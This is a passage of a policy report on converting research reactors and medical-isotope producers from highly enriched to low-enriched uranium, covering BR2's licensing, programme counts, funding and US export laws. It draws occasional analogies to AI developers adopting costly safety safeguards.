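Running at higher power reduces the margin between normal operation and overheating, and it may require new pumps, new pipes and a new licence. NIST plans to stay at 20 MW and improve its cold source instead. A cold source chills neutrons with liquid hydrogen to make them more useful for studying materials, so a better one gives researchers more usable neutrons from a core with a lower flux. A reactor could also run for more days between refuellings, so that a sample receives the same total dose at a lower flux. This is as good as the original flux for some users, but an experimenter who needs a short, intense exposure would still be worse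 off.

Operators have also compromised on design. MIT's fuel plates have fine grooves that help shed heat, but the grooves would have made the new fuel harder to manufacture. The reactor's staff agreed to omit them after calculations showed that doing so would have little effect on safety.

These remedies depart somewhat from the 1980 criterion, which gave flux per unit of power as its example of performance. A reactor that restores its flux by running at 18% more power has still lost about 15% by that measure. The early conversion programmes did not consider power increases. The later approach, judging whether the reactor can still do its job, is more useful to experimenters and gives engineers more ways to satisfy an operator. Measuring the AI safety tax only by a model's test scores before and after safety training would likewise miss any compensating changes the developer makes elsewhere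 in the product.

All these figures are calculations for reactors that have not yet converted. The methods are well established, and engineers can check them against the reactors' current behaviour with HEU, so the actual flux seems unlikely to differ much from the calculated values. The power increases are less certain because they also depend on regulators and budgets.

### BR2: from calculation to a licence application

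BR2 has progressed furthest among the high-performance reactors, and it has faced most of the difficulties above. By 2009 its engineers had calculated that the reactor could run on LEU if someone could make and qualify a uranium-molybdenum dispersion fuel. They then began working on a detailed safety case with Argonne National Laboratory, the American centre for conversion analysis.

Dionne, Olson and colleagues (2012), in *Steady-State Safety Basis and Performance Evaluation of the BR2 Core*, compared the two fuels in a computer model of a typical core. The loss of flux varied with the position in the reactor:

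| Use of the position | Change in thermal (slow) neutron flux | Change in fast neutron flux |
|---|---|---|
| Iridium-192 | −14% | −7% |
| Molybdenum-99 | −13% | −12% |
| Other radioisotopes | −10% | No change |
| Silicon for electronics | −6% | −4% |

The Belgian and American engineers considered these losses acceptable, but they are not trivial. BR2 produces a quarter of the world's molybdenum-99, so a 13% fall in its output would cut world supply by about 3% if nobody made up the difference. However, the model predicted that the LEU core could run for 34 days without refuelling, compared with 26 days for the HEU core at the same power. BR2 could therefore raise its average power somewhat and recover part of the flux without using more fuel.

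A safety case for BR2 has to cover many different cores because the reactor runs about seven cycles a year and its operators can rearrange the core between cycles to suit their customers. More than a dozen Argonne specialists have worked on the conversion, and gHale reports that their technical support has lasted a decade so far.

During that time, BR2's planned fuel changed from uranium-molybdenum to a high-density silicide, which the French company Framatome is preparing to produce on an industrial scale. Lin, Rykhlevskii and colleagues explain in *BR2 fuel element hydraulic analyses for reactor conversion* that the change also required small alterations to the shape of the fuel element.

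In 2016, the National Academies roughly estimated that BR2 would need fuel enriched to about 22% even with silicide at 5.8 grams per cubic centimetre. That enrichment was slightly too high to avoid being classed as HEU. They assumed fuel of the same shape and ignored many details of the core. The more ambitious alloy had received most of the attention for nearly two decades, but a modest improvement to silicide, which manufacturers already understood, reached a licence application first.

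SCK CEN's *BR2 uses low-enriched uranium as fuel* describes three stages of testing. Engineers first irradiated small samples in moderate conditions, then full-sized plates at higher power, and finally complete assemblies in ordinary operation. In 2023, three LEU assemblies were part of BR2's working fuel for two cycles. Framatome delivered three more in April 2025 to show that it could supply the fuel. These completed a representative series of cycles with no reported defects, according to World Nuclear News' *Framatome to supply low-enriched fuel for Belgium's BR2 research reactor*.

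SCK CEN had hoped to convert its BR2 reactor in 2026. Instead, it submitted its safety report that April and intends to start converting soon after approval, which it hopes to get in 2027. Dalton reports that the regulator has followed the project from the beginning, which should make an unexpected objection less likely. BR2 was also due in 2026 for the safety review that decides whether it runs for another ten years.

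BR2 still runs on 93% enriched fuel from the United States. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Belgian BR2 reactor prepares conversion to LEU fuel* (2026) dates the latest American export licence for this fuel to May 2023. The tests are good evidence that BR2 can run safely with a few LEU assemblies among its HEU ones, but the evidence for an all-LEU core still comes from calculations.

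### A halfway fuel that was already available

Because better fuels were taking so long, the National Academies proposed an interim step in 2016. High-performance reactors could use the silicide fuel already on the market, enriched to an intermediate level. For most of them, 30–45% enrichment would be enough to avoid losing performance or shortening the cycle. They could switch in about five years, and over 17 years this would avoid shipments of more than three tonnes of weapon-grade uranium.

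Intermediate fuel is still HEU, so it removes only part of the danger. By the committee's rough index, lowering enrichment from 93% to 45% makes the material about 40% less attractive for weapons, and lowering it to 20% makes it nearly 70% less attractive. The index allows for the larger quantities of fuel a reactor would need. The committee acknowledged that relaxing the 20% threshold might look like a retreat from the goal of ending civilian HEU use. Operators would also have to pay for two conversions and go through licensing twice. The committee thought they might prefer to do nothing for two decades.

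Ten years later, BR2, for one, has not taken the interim step. In hindsight that may have been reasonable, since its full conversion is now close. The case for the interim step was stronger for reactors that may not convert until the 2030s. AI developers could face the same choice between a partial safeguard that is ready now and a better one that may take years.

### Feasible designs and unwilling operators

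Irradiation tests can show that a fuel survives, and calculations can show how much flux a reactor would keep, but neither can show whether an operator will convert. The National Academies divide a conversion into nine steps, three of which are mainly nontechnical: the opening negotiation, the official decision to convert and the granting of a licence.

In 2016 the committee found that operators of high-performance reactors accepted conversion but were not seriously planning for it, because the deadlines were so far away. It compared them to operators who know they must renew a licence in 20 years and may not start planning for another ten. Some of this delay is sensible, since an operator can't finish a safety case for a fuel that doesn't yet exist. But it also means that operators give up almost nothing by promising to convert when the fuel is ready, and no one can tell whether they will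 keep that promise until the fuel arrives.

In 2016 Russia had no plans to convert its MIR.M1 reactor, although Russian engineers had found that converting it to a medium-density uranium-molybdenum fuel was feasible, with no loss of performance and no effect on safety. Russia was developing that fuel mainly for export.

If the calculations were right, the loss of flux could not explain the decision. Conversion would still have required money, staff time and a new licence, and the adoption inequality predicts that even these modest requirements are enough to deter an operator who expects little benefit and faces no outside pressure.

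## Programme records: how many reactors changed, how fast and who paid

The American conversion programme had converted 39 research reactors to low-enriched uranium (LEU) by July 2004. Its official total, which also counts reactors that closed, reached 111 by the end of September 2025. Closures made up nearly half of the growth up to 2016, usually for reasons unrelated to the programme.

### What the official totals include

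The first total in the table below comes from GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2004) and the second from the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *GTRI announces reactor conversions, fuel removals*. The approximate splits for 2009 and 2015 come from adding the National Academies' yearly figures to the 2004 count. NNSA gave the 2016 split in Physics Today's *Reactor conversions need time, not more money* (2016). The last two totals come from budget requests, the earlier of which is the Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation FY 2026 Congressional Justification*.

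| Date | Official total | Converted | Confirmed shut down | Target list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2004 | 39 | 39 | Not counted | 105 |
| September 2009 | 67 | About 60 | About 7 | 129 |
| Early 2015 | 90 | About 66 | About 23 | 200 |
| April 2016 | 95 | 69 | 26 | 156 |
| September 2024 | 109 | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| September 2025 | 111 | Not given | Not given | Not given |

Changes to the target list make progress hard to judge. The share of listed reactors that had converted or closed rose from 37% in 2004 to 52% in 2009, then fell to 45% in 2015 because the list had grown by 71 reactors while the number converted or closed had grown by only 23. The share rose to 61% a year later, mostly because the list had shrunk.

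In 2004 the Department of Energy knew of 161 working reactors designed for HEU but left 56 of them off its list of reactors to convert. Some had military or similar uses, some were in countries that were not cooperating, such as China, and some might not have operated long enough to justify a new fuel. The list later grew, partly because the National Academies recommended in 2009 that the programme consider defence-oriented reactors.

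Very few of the closures resulted from efforts to reduce HEU use, according to the National Academies. Some reactors closed because computer models had made them obsolete, and others because they no longer had a purpose or their owners wanted to save money. Two of the three reactors shut down in 2014 were on a Russian icebreaker, the *Rossiya*.

The total also includes plants that make medical isotopes, which can use HEU as a raw material whatever fuel the reactor runs on. The total included one such plant in April 2016 and now covers all the major producers of molybdenum-99, so some of the 16 additions since then are probably isotope plants.

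The programme counts a reactor as converted once the operator loads the first LEU assembly. At least eight of the 39 reactors on GAO's 2004 list had only partly converted. The University of Michigan's reactor, the programme's demonstration project, received its first LEU in 1981. It took three years to convert fully, and its spent HEU stayed on site until October 1987.

Counting reactors also gives a teaching reactor that uses almost no fuel the same weight as one that uses 120 kg of HEU a year. Argonne estimated that the 39 reactors had together used about 240 kg a year before converting, while the 66 still to convert were using more than 800 kg. About 728 kg of that went to the 31 reactors for which no suitable LEU fuel existed. If the other 35 had all converted at once, the remaining HEU use would have fallen by only about a tenth.

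In 2016 the National Academies recommended that the programme report partial conversions, full conversions and shutdowns separately, and state how much it had reduced the HEU held at reactor sites. The Department of Energy's budget request for fiscal 2027 still gives a single total. A count of AI developers that have adopted a safeguard would need similar distinctions, because a company might apply it to only one of its products, or to a model it was about to withdraw.

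### Pace and missed deadlines

The programme averaged about 1.5 conversions a year from 1978 to 2004. The rate rose to 3.6 a year from 2004 to 2008, under the new Global Threat Reduction Initiative, then fell to 1.5 a year from 2009 to 2014. As conversions slowed, shutdowns rose from about one a year to about three, so the combined total kept growing at nearly the same rate and the slowdown was easy to miss.

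In 2015 the programme expected the combined rate, then more than four a year, to continue until 2035. The total rose by only 16 between April 2016 and September 2025, or about 1.7 a year. At that rate, the 45 facilities left from the 2016 list would take until the early 2050s. This is a rough extrapolation, and Russia has so many of the remaining reactors that a change in its policy alone could make it wrong.

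The official completion date has moved further away each time:

| Year of forecast | Expected completion | Years remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 2012 | 8 |
| 2009 | 2018 | 9 |
| 2015 | 2035 | 20 |

The longer target list explains part of the move from 2018 to 2035. For the high-performance reactors, the date moved mainly because the programme had underestimated the difficulty of the new fuels. In 2004, GAO found that the schedule for the monolithic fuel assumed every phase of testing would succeed, so any failure would cause a delay.

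People involved disagreed about how much of the delay was avoidable. Peter Hanlon, an NNSA official, told Physics Today that more money would not have sped up the experiments. Alan Kuperman of the University of Texas at Austin partly blamed mismanagement, saying the department had spent years on fuels that nobody could manufacture. The National Academies found that the programme had not involved manufacturers in developing the fuel and that poor risk management had probably lengthened the schedule, which supports some of Kuperman's criticism. Better planning might at least have avoided some of the tests.

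The National Academies considered even the 2035 date highly uncertain, mainly for nontechnical reasons such as the breakdown in cooperation with Russia. In 2016, the American high-performance reactors were due to convert between 2026 and 2032, starting with Missouri's. In June 2026 officials were still discussing how to qualify the fuel, so that schedule has probably slipped too.

### Who paid for conversion

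In 2004 a suitable LEU fuel already existed for 35 of the 66 reactors still using HEU, but only four of the 35 had plans to convert. GAO concluded that many of the others lacked incentives, funding or both.

The US government paid for much of the work that all operators could share. The conversion programme spent about $139 million between 1978 and 2003, in 2003 dollars, mostly on developing and testing fuels. That averages about $3.6 million for each of the 39 conversions, but the average is a poor guide to what a conversion costs because it includes spending on fuels that no reactor could yet use and excludes the replacement fuel.

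The bill for the replacement fuel depended on where the reactor was and who had supplied it. The table shows the arrangements in 2004:

| Item | Who paid |
|---|---|
| Developing LEU fuels | Mainly the US government, with help from other countries on tests |
| Analysing a reactor's safety and performance | The US programme, which provided technical help through Argonne |
| New fuel for an American university reactor | The US government |
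| New fuel for a foreign reactor using American HEU | The operator |
| New fuel for a foreign reactor using Russian HEU | Sometimes the US government, if the HEU went back to Russia |

The operator of a reactor in Jamaica wanted to convert and expected LEU to improve the reactor's performance, but the new fuel would have cost $1.5 million, more than the operator could afford. The existing HEU could last another 20 years. Under the 2004 rules, the United States could not buy the LEU because the reactor's HEU was American. It had already spent $4 million on LEU for a Romanian reactor in exchange for the return of Russian HEU, and that reactor still needed more.

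The US government paid to convert American university reactors, and its own budget was the obstacle. The Department of Energy converted 11 of them between 1984 and 2000 for about $0.4 million to $1.6 million each, mostly the cost of making the fuel. It then estimated that the remaining six would cost $5 million to $10 million each. Officials said the estimate was higher because four of the six used a fuel no longer made in the United States, which the department would have to buy in France. An engineer who tracked these costs for the department had earlier told GAO that each conversion would cost $2 million to $4 million, and the department could not document either estimate. The State Department suspected the office responsible of overstating costs to avoid pressure to spend the money.

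Published cost estimates for AI safeguards may have the same problem when they come from a developer that would rather not adopt them. In the reactor case, the State Department could at least compare the estimate with the costs of earlier conversions.

The United States has since offered more help with fuel. The fiscal 2026 budget request describes replacement LEU as a possible incentive for countries that are not high-income to give up weapons-usable material. The 2027 request mentions the same incentive without the income limit.

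### Taking back the old fuel

Reactor operators must dispose of their spent fuel, but few have anywhere to send it. The United States used this as an incentive by offering to take back American-origin spent fuel from operators who agreed to convert. An earlier take-back policy for HEU fuel lapsed at the end of 1988, and the current programme began in 1996. Japan's Materials Testing Reactor converted in 1994, during the gap, so the offer was not essential to every conversion.

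The American offer to take back spent fuel mattered to operators who used a lot of fuel. The High Flux Reactor at Petten in the Netherlands used 38 kg of HEU a year, so it regularly needed new fuel and had to dispose of the old. Its operator formally agreed to convert so that it could keep receiving American HEU in the meantime and send spent fuel back. Germany's FRJ-2 reactor also agreed to convert as a condition of returning its fuel. GAO credits American policy with influencing some of these decisions, but at Petten the take-back offer came with a condition on HEU exports, and nobody can tell how much each contributed.

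Neither form of pressure worked on reactors with lifetime cores, which hold enough fuel to last until the reactor closes. Operators in France, Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom had such reactors and no plans to convert them. They needed no new HEU and had no spent fuel to return, and converting would have meant discarding usable fuel they had already bought. Similarly, an AI developer that has downloaded an open-weight model needs nothing more from its supplier.

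Take-back also depends on the supplier doing what it agreed to do. One American university converted its reactor in 2000 but was still storing its old HEU in 2004, although the operator was eager to send it away. Congress added $2.5 million to the budget for the Department of Energy to remove it, but only after a group of reactor operators lobbied for the money.

By the end of 2014 the programme had removed 1,264 kg of American-origin HEU and 2,121 kg of Russian-origin HEU. The American programme was due to end in May 2019, with a few exceptions. The United States still removes HEU from civilian sites abroad, but under the 2027 budget request it would take back American-origin LEU only case by case. This weakens operators' incentive to convert now, because a converted reactor keeps producing spent LEU that they must store or dispose of.

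### The attempt to end the American conversions

A group of experts who reviewed the programme before 2016 said its long schedule was the greatest risk, because nobody could guarantee political support and funding for that long. The National Academies saw no immediate sign that support was weakening. About a decade later, the department proposed to stop converting the six American high-performance reactors altogether.

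The proposal came in the budget request for fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025. The department asked for $63.4 million for the budget line that includes conversion, 56% less than the year before. It requested no new money for the six reactors, and planned to use leftover funds to finish the irradiation tests under way and document the results. It cited "higher priority national security work" elsewhere in NNSA, and did not argue that the fuel had failed or that the reactors no longer needed to convert.

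Congress instead enacted $143.2 million, more than twice the request and almost exactly the previous year's amount. The House had initially proposed $1.98 billion for NNSA's nonproliferation work as a whole, according to the House Appropriations Committee, but the final law provided $2.37 billion.

| Fiscal year | Status | Conversion and uranium supply ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Enacted | 166.7 |
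| 2025 | Enacted | 143.2 |
| 2026 | Requested | 63.4 |
| 2026 | Enacted | 143.2 |
| 2027 | Requested | 117.8 |
| 2028 | Planned request | 130.4 |
| 2031 | Planned request | 138.4 |

The 2027 request is 18% below the 2026 amount, but it doesn't repeat the proposal to end the American conversions. The department explains that Congress gave the six reactors more in 2026 than the department had requested, and that the department will keep spending this money throughout 2027. NNSA's total budget would rise by 29% from 2026 to 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues*.

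The figures in the table are also a poor measure of spending on conversion alone. The same budget line funds the recovery of scrap uranium and the dilution of surplus HEU, partly to supply LEU fuel to companies developing new power reactors. The 2027 request includes a new contract for this work. Funding for conversion could therefore fall while the budget line stayed the same.

The American conversions appear to be continuing. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the reactors at MIT, NIST and the University of Missouri, scheduled a two-day meeting with the programme for 16–17 June 2026. According to the NRC's notice, *Closed Meeting with DOE NNSA on HEU to LEU Conversion* (2026), the agenda covered qualifying the new fuel, making it and converting the three reactors. The meeting was closed to the public, and the notice does not show how far the work has progressed.

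Funding for 2027 depends on Congress again. The House Appropriations Committee approved its version of the spending bill by 34 votes to 25 on 20 May, according to its *Committee Approves FY27 Energy and Water Development Appropriations Act* (2026). E&E News, in *House Energy-Water bill backs nuclear and AI, cuts renewables*, expected no final compromise until after the November elections.

The adoption inequality leaves out the risk, shown by this episode, that a promised subsidy may no longer exist when the fuel is ready. An operator who faces that risk may find it cheaper to wait than to prepare for conversion. Any government that offered to pay AI developers to adopt a costly safeguard would have the same problem if it renewed the payments annually.

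### What the records can show about causes

Conversions slowed after 2009. By then many of the reactors that could use existing fuels had already converted, and those left either needed a fuel that didn't exist or had owners with other reasons not to convert. The pace would probably have fallen even if the programme had been run as well as before. The totals therefore don't show that the programme was to blame for the slowdown, or that it caused every conversion on its list.

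Three of the foreign reactors that GAO listed in 2004 as able to convert but without plans to do so had closed by 2013: one in Halifax, Canada, the Netherlands' LFR and Imperial College's Consort reactor in Britain. Each closure ended a reactor's use of HEU without its operator ever accepting LEU. Three of the 31 reactors that had no suitable fuel in 2004, including Poland's MARIA, had converted by the end of 2012. For their operators, the lack of suitable fuel seems to have been a real obstacle and not just an excuse.

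The conversion totals also leave out new reactors designed for LEU from the start. The State Department pointed out in 2004 that a growing number of new research reactors worldwide were designed this way. The programme may deserve some credit, since some designers may have chosen LEU because the programme had developed good fuels or because HEU had become hard to buy, but others might have chosen it anyway.

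The six American university reactors come closest to a test of whether money mattered. LEU fuel was available to all six, and five of the operators expected it to perform adequately. None was in a hurry to convert, because they thought their HEU was unlikely to be stolen. One said that even experienced staff would need almost two days to reach the fuel through its concrete enclosure. But all six said they would convert if the government paid.

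After GAO's review, the department agreed to speed up these conversions. By September 2009 the number of converted American reactors had risen from 11 to 17. One of the six, at the University of Wisconsin, had just switched. The operators had said in advance that they were waiting for funding, so this is fairly good evidence that funding made the difference. A subsidy alone might not have been enough, because NRC rules required these reactors to convert once a suitable fuel and federal money were both available.

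## Natural experiments in law: what export and purchasing rules did

A 1986 rule required American university reactors to convert from highly enriched uranium (HEU). In 1992 Congress made HEU exports conditional on a promise to convert, and in 2005 it relaxed that condition for makers of medical isotopes. The American Medical Isotopes Production Act of 2012 then set a date for cutting off their supply of HEU.

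The 2012 Act had the clearest result. By 2023 all the major producers of the medical isotope molybdenum-99 had stopped making it from HEU. But money, technology and politics were also changing during those years, so none of these before-and-after comparisons isolates the effect of the rules.

### The 1986 rule for American reactors

The NRC's *Limiting the Use of Highly Enriched Uranium in Domestically Licensed Research* (1986) required anyone who wanted to build a new HEU-fuelled research reactor to show that it had a "unique purpose". Operators of existing reactors had to stop ordering HEU once an acceptable LEU fuel was available, and replace the HEU they already held. The rule took effect on 27 March 1986 and potentially affected 28 reactors, 16 of which had lifetime cores. It did not cover the Department of Energy's own reactors.

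Existing reactors had to convert only if the federal government paid. An operator without federal funding only had to tell NRC so every 12 months. Federal money could cover new fuel, transport, safety analyses and some of the revenue lost while the reactor was shut. NRC also waived its fees. Universities were afraid of long legal proceedings, so NRC's own staff would defend a conversion order if anyone demanded a hearing. NRC estimated the total cost at $12–16 million, or about half a million dollars per reactor.

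Commissioner Asselstine objected that this created a "loophole" for commercial operators, who would never have to convert if Congress did not pay. Universities had long relied on federal support, but the commission had not discussed whether companies would suffer severe hardship without it. The loophole was small because only four operators were commercial. A rule for AI developers with the same clause would exempt most of the industry in any year without government funding.

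The unique-purpose exemption covered work that operators could not reasonably do without HEU, such as research that needed a neutron flux only HEU could provide. NRC intended it for work of scientific merit and did not accept economic benefit as a reason. An exempt reactor still had to use fuel as close to 20% enrichment as it could get. Existing operators had to apply by 29 September 1986, which made it harder for them to claim a unique purpose years later, when a suitable low-enriched fuel became available.

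The six university reactors that waited until after 2004 for federal money had been subject to the rule all along. The rule probably helped by preventing operators from refusing to convert once the money was available.

The NRC also hoped that American conversions would encourage foreign operators to follow, but the State Department expected only a marginal effect on negotiations with them. Congress later put stronger pressure on foreign operators by using their need for American uranium.

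### The Schumer Amendment: fuel in exchange for a promise

The 1992 amendment, named after Representative Charles Schumer, applied to HEU exports for use as reactor fuel or as targets. A target is a small piece of uranium, separate from the fuel, that an operator places in a reactor to make isotopes. The text in the Congressional Record's *"Schumer Amendment" to the Energy Policy Act of 1992* (1992) allows NRC to license an export only if:

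- the reactor cannot use an existing fuel or target of lower enrichment
- the recipient promises to switch to LEU as soon as the reactor can use it
- the United States is actively developing an LEU fuel or target for that reactor

The third condition also bound the United States. If the government stopped developing LEU for a reactor, the NRC could no longer license HEU for that reactor.

The amendment was fairly generous to operators. An LEU fuel counted as usable only if the American conversion programme had qualified it, the reactor could still carry out "the large majority" of its experiments and isotope production, and using the fuel would not cause "a large percentage increase" in the reactor's total operating cost. Like the international criterion of 1980, the law set no numerical limit for either phrase.

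American HEU exports fell from nearly 700 kg in 1978 to about 160 kg in 1990, then to zero in 1995 and 1996, so more than three-quarters of the decline came before the amendment. Some operators, such as Petten's, did promise to convert so they could keep receiving HEU. Others avoided the condition by getting HEU from other suppliers.

For a reactor with no suitable LEU fuel, the law required only a promise to convert. Thirty years after the Schumer Amendment, the United States was still supplying weapons-grade fuel to BR2 in Belgium and the high-flux reactor in Grenoble. Physics Today's *DOE medical isotope campaign nears completion* (2022) gives BR2's annual consumption as 20–30 kg, and reports that the Grenoble institute had asked for another 130 kg and did not expect to convert until 2031. The institute said this amount would last through 2026, while Alan Kuperman, who had drafted the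 amendment as a congressional aide, thought it would last through 2028. Even when a law makes exports conditional on a promise to convert, the supplier still has to judge how much fuel the operator needs until then.

### The Burr Amendment: an exemption for isotope producers

In August 2005 Congress exempted medical isotope production from the Schumer conditions. The exemption, named after Richard Burr, covered exports to Canada, Belgium, France, Germany and the Netherlands. Isotope producers in these countries no longer had to promise to switch to LEU targets, but the reactors that irradiated the targets still had to use LEU fuel or have an agreement to convert when they could.

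The new law also set a test for ending the exemption. Producers that did not use HEU had to be able to meet American demand reliably, at a cost increase of less than 10% (reprinted in the National Academies' *Section 630 of the Energy Policy Act of 2005*).

Supporters of the exemption argued that the Schumer conditions might interrupt the supply of isotopes to patients. Opponents replied that those conditions already allowed HEU exports until an affordable alternative existed, and that the exemption would remove the producers' reason to look for one.

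Neither the strict rule nor the relaxed one led the two main European producers to convert. According to the National Academies' *Molybdenum-99 for Medical Imaging* (2016), Belgium's Institute for Radioelements (IRE) and Mallinckrodt in the Netherlands began developing LEU targets in 2010, 18 years after the Schumer Amendment and five years after the Burr Amendment. Neither company had started converting when the Burr Amendment relaxed the rule, so the relaxation may have delayed conversion but cannot have reversed it.

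South Africa's NTP Radioisotopes is a useful comparison because it used South African HEU, so American export law did not affect its supply. It began work on LEU targets in 2007 and was selling molybdenum-99 made from them by 2011. The European companies could probably have started earlier too, although NTP's task was somewhat easier because its old targets used 45% enriched uranium, while theirs used weapons-grade material.

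### What producers stood to lose

The United States uses about half of the world's molybdenum-99. Its hospitals use the decay product, technetium-99m, in about 40,000 procedures a day, including scans for heart disease and cancer. Nobody can stockpile molybdenum-99, because half of it decays every 66 hours. A stoppage at a large producer affects hospitals within days, so the producers' warnings were hard for a government to ignore.

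Switching to LEU also reduced how much producers got from each target. An LEU target of the same design and size as an HEU one yields only about a fifth as much molybdenum-99. IRE and Mallinckrodt raised this to about 80% of the old yield by packing in more uranium, enlarging the uranium layer and changing how they irradiated the targets, so they still had to process about 25% more targets to make the same amount of isotope.

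Their concern about untested processes was also justified. The new targets had a harder aluminium casing, and magnesium from it formed a fine solid that clogged the filters. Some batches of molybdenum-99 also contained radioactive tungsten, which engineers eventually traced to the welding of the targets. LEU targets produce about 50 times more plutonium and similar elements for the same amount of molybdenum-99, and the US drug regulator asked Mallinckrodt to find a way to measure each of these elements in its product. The companies dealt with these problems, but some told the National Academies that filtering was still difficult.

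One producer estimated that each company was spending $25 million to $40 million on conversion. The National Academies could not check this figure because the companies kept their costs confidential. By 2016 the US government had contributed $9.4 million to IRE's conversion and $4.6 million to Mallinckrodt's. If the estimate was right, the two companies or their other backers had to provide most of the money.

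Advocates of conversion pointed out that making molybdenum-99 consumes 3% or less of the HEU in a target, which leaves weapons-grade waste at the processing plant. They could also point to the Australian Nuclear Science and Technology Organisation (ANSTO), which had always used LEU targets, and to NTP, which had shown by 2011 that an existing HEU producer could switch to LEU.

### A cut-off date with a way out

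The American Medical Isotopes Production Act of 2012 became law on 2 January 2013. The current statute, in the U.S. Code's *Further restrictions on exports*, bars NRC from licensing HEU exports for medical isotopes from seven years after that date. Three provisions protected patients:

- The ban could start only after the Secretaries of Energy and of Health jointly certified that there was enough molybdenum-99 made without HEU.
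- If there was not enough, the Secretary of Energy could delay the ban by up to six years.
- In a critical shortage after the ban began, the government could suspend it for up to 12 months, but only if Congress passed a joint resolution.

The joint certification concerned whether there was enough isotope for American patients, and it did not include the 10% cost limit of 2005. A producer could therefore no longer keep its HEU supply by showing that LEU was too expensive. The Act also required the Department of Energy to support new American producers.

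The export ban applied to IRE, Mallinckrodt and Canada's Nordion, the three large producers that used American HEU. The table combines dates from the National Academies with dates from NNSA's announcement that all the major producers had converted.

| Producer | Source of HEU for targets | Began work on LEU targets | Fully on LEU targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANSTO, Australia | None | Not applicable | Always |
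| NTP, South Africa | South Africa | 2007 | 2017 |
| Mallinckrodt, later Curium, Netherlands | United States | 2010 | 2018 |
| IRE, Belgium | United States | 2010 | 2023 |
| Nordion, Canada | United States | 2015 | Did not convert |

Nordion stopped producing molybdenum-99 from HEU because the Canadian reactor it relied on ended routine production in 2016. It planned to make the isotope from LEU at the University of Missouri with General Atomics, but General Atomics later abandoned the project. The other two companies that faced the ban converted to LEU.

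IRE was the slowest to convert. In 2016 it expected to sell its first molybdenum-99 from LEU targets in 2017 and finish converting in 2019, just before the ban was due, but the National Academies warned that further technical problems could delay it. Nuclear Engineering International's *Belgium's IRE moves to 100% low enriched uranium* dates the Belgian regulator's approval to April 2020 and the first batch to May.

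On 2 January 2020, the day the ban was due to begin, the Secretary of Energy delayed it by certifying that there was not enough molybdenum-99 made without HEU. According to the Department of Energy's *Exports of U.S.-Origin Highly Enriched Uranium for Medical Isotope Production* (2020), the delay would last no more than two years, although the law allowed six. In April 2020 the NRC issued the last export licence for HEU targets, which covered 4.5 kg for IRE's production and expired in December 2021. That month the two secretaries certified that supply was sufficient, and the certification took effect on 2 January 2022 (Department of Energy, 2021).

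IRE finished converting in March 2023, more than a year after the ban took effect, so in the meantime it presumably used HEU that it or its target manufacturer already held. The short extension seems to have worked well because it gave IRE time to begin producing with LEU, but not enough for the company to count on American HEU for the rest of the decade.

The European producers started work in 2010, more than two years before the Act passed, so its passage cannot be why they started. They may have expected it, or worried about the American competitors that the US government had begun to fund in 2009. At the 2012 Nuclear Security Summit, the governments of Belgium, France and the Netherlands also pledged with the United States to end this use of HEU. In 2016 the National Academies concluded that the Act was speeding up conversion, and that American money and technical help had probably done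 so too. That seems right, since both companies had a plan before the deadline and both needed help to carry it out.

### Shortages and old reactors

In 2016 the National Academies warned that severe shortages were possible, mainly because Canada was about to stop routine production. World Nuclear News' *Report warns of medical isotopes shortage in USA* put the Canadian reactor's share of world supply at 40%. Long, unplanned shutdowns of old reactors had caused earlier severe shortages. Keeping HEU targets would not have prevented those shortages, because a closed reactor cannot irradiate any target.

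Conversion could still make a shortage somewhat worse. A producer that has to process 25% more targets for the same output has less spare capacity to cover for a rival, unless it expands. The Department of Energy also agreed with the producers that the original date was too early. If the ban had begun in January 2020 and could not be delayed, IRE would have lost its supply of American HEU four months before it made its first LEU batch.

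The collapse in supply that critics of the ban feared does not seem to have happened. NNSA (2026) still puts American use at over 40,000 procedures a day, roughly the figure the agency gave before the ban. A rounded figure would not show temporary shortages, so it is weak evidence that patients never had to wait.

The attempt to create American producers has been much less successful. According to Physics Today, NNSA awarded $256 million to seven companies between 2012 and early 2022, and three of them gave up. One of the others, NorthStar, had been producing molybdenum-99 since 2018 and said it could meet 20% of American demand. But by April 2026, the United States was again importing all of its molybdenum-99, and NNSA called the risk of disruption "unacceptable". Another company, SHINE, had built 75% of a plant that could supply up to three-quarters of American demand, but production was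 still about two years away. The government had conditionally offered SHINE a loan of up to $263 million.

The alternative that made the export ban workable therefore came mostly from existing foreign producers that converted. A government planning a similar ban on a risky kind of AI system might do better to help current developers switch to a safer kind than to wait for new developers to offer one.

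### Did the extra payment matter?

From 1 January 2013, Medicare, the US health insurance programme mainly for older people, paid hospitals an extra $10 for each dose of technetium-99m made without HEU. Patients contributed $2 of this, according to RACmonitor. The payment was meant to cover the higher price of isotopes from producers that had stopped using HEU. Vizient's *Another drug shortage. Another price hike* said it did not cover the full difference. Vizient buys supplies for hospitals, so it had an interest in a larger payment.

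NTP's behaviour suggests that the payment did not create enough demand by itself. In 2015, two years after the payment became available, only about half of NTP's production runs used LEU targets. The company told the National Academies that it could switch completely in about eight days if demand warranted it. NTP also sold to other countries, so the weak demand wasn't entirely American.

Without waiting for a ban, the Veterans Administration also gave preference to molybdenum-99 made without HEU, and a group of 83 nuclear pharmacies planned to switch to it. But Diagnostic and Interventional Cardiology (2016) reported that companies using LEU were at a competitive disadvantage as long as the cheaper HEU product stayed on the market. The five AI companies in the earlier example faced the same problem. The export ban reduced the disadvantage by ending the supply of American HEU to every producer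 that still depended on it.

Medicare ended the supplement after 31 December 2025, on the grounds that its ordinary rates would by then reflect the full cost of isotopes made without HEU. A new $10 payment replaced it in 2026. According to ASNC's *CMS finalizes hospital outpatient payments for 2026*, a dose qualifies only if at least half of the molybdenum-99 in the device that supplied it was made in the United States. The country was making none in April 2026, so hospitals probably could not yet claim the payment.

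### When a supplier's leverage worked

The United States had the most influence over producers that needed its next shipment of HEU. IRE and Mallinckrodt used American HEU and could not easily replace it, whereas Russia made molybdenum-99 with its own HEU and in 2016 had made no public commitment to change. NTP converted without this pressure, but it and its state-owned partner had received $24.3 million from the US government by 2016, more than IRE and Mallinckrodt combined. This suggests that a supplier country without leverage may have to pay more for conversion.

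The United States also lost its leverage once the uranium had left the country. Producers that had converted still held large quantities of weapons-grade waste from their old targets. The Department of Energy did not own this waste and could not force anyone to return or dilute it. As of 2016, Canada had agreed to send some back, but the Netherlands had no plans to do so and South Africa was unwilling to discuss dilution in detail. An AI supplier would have the same difficulty with chips it had already sold.

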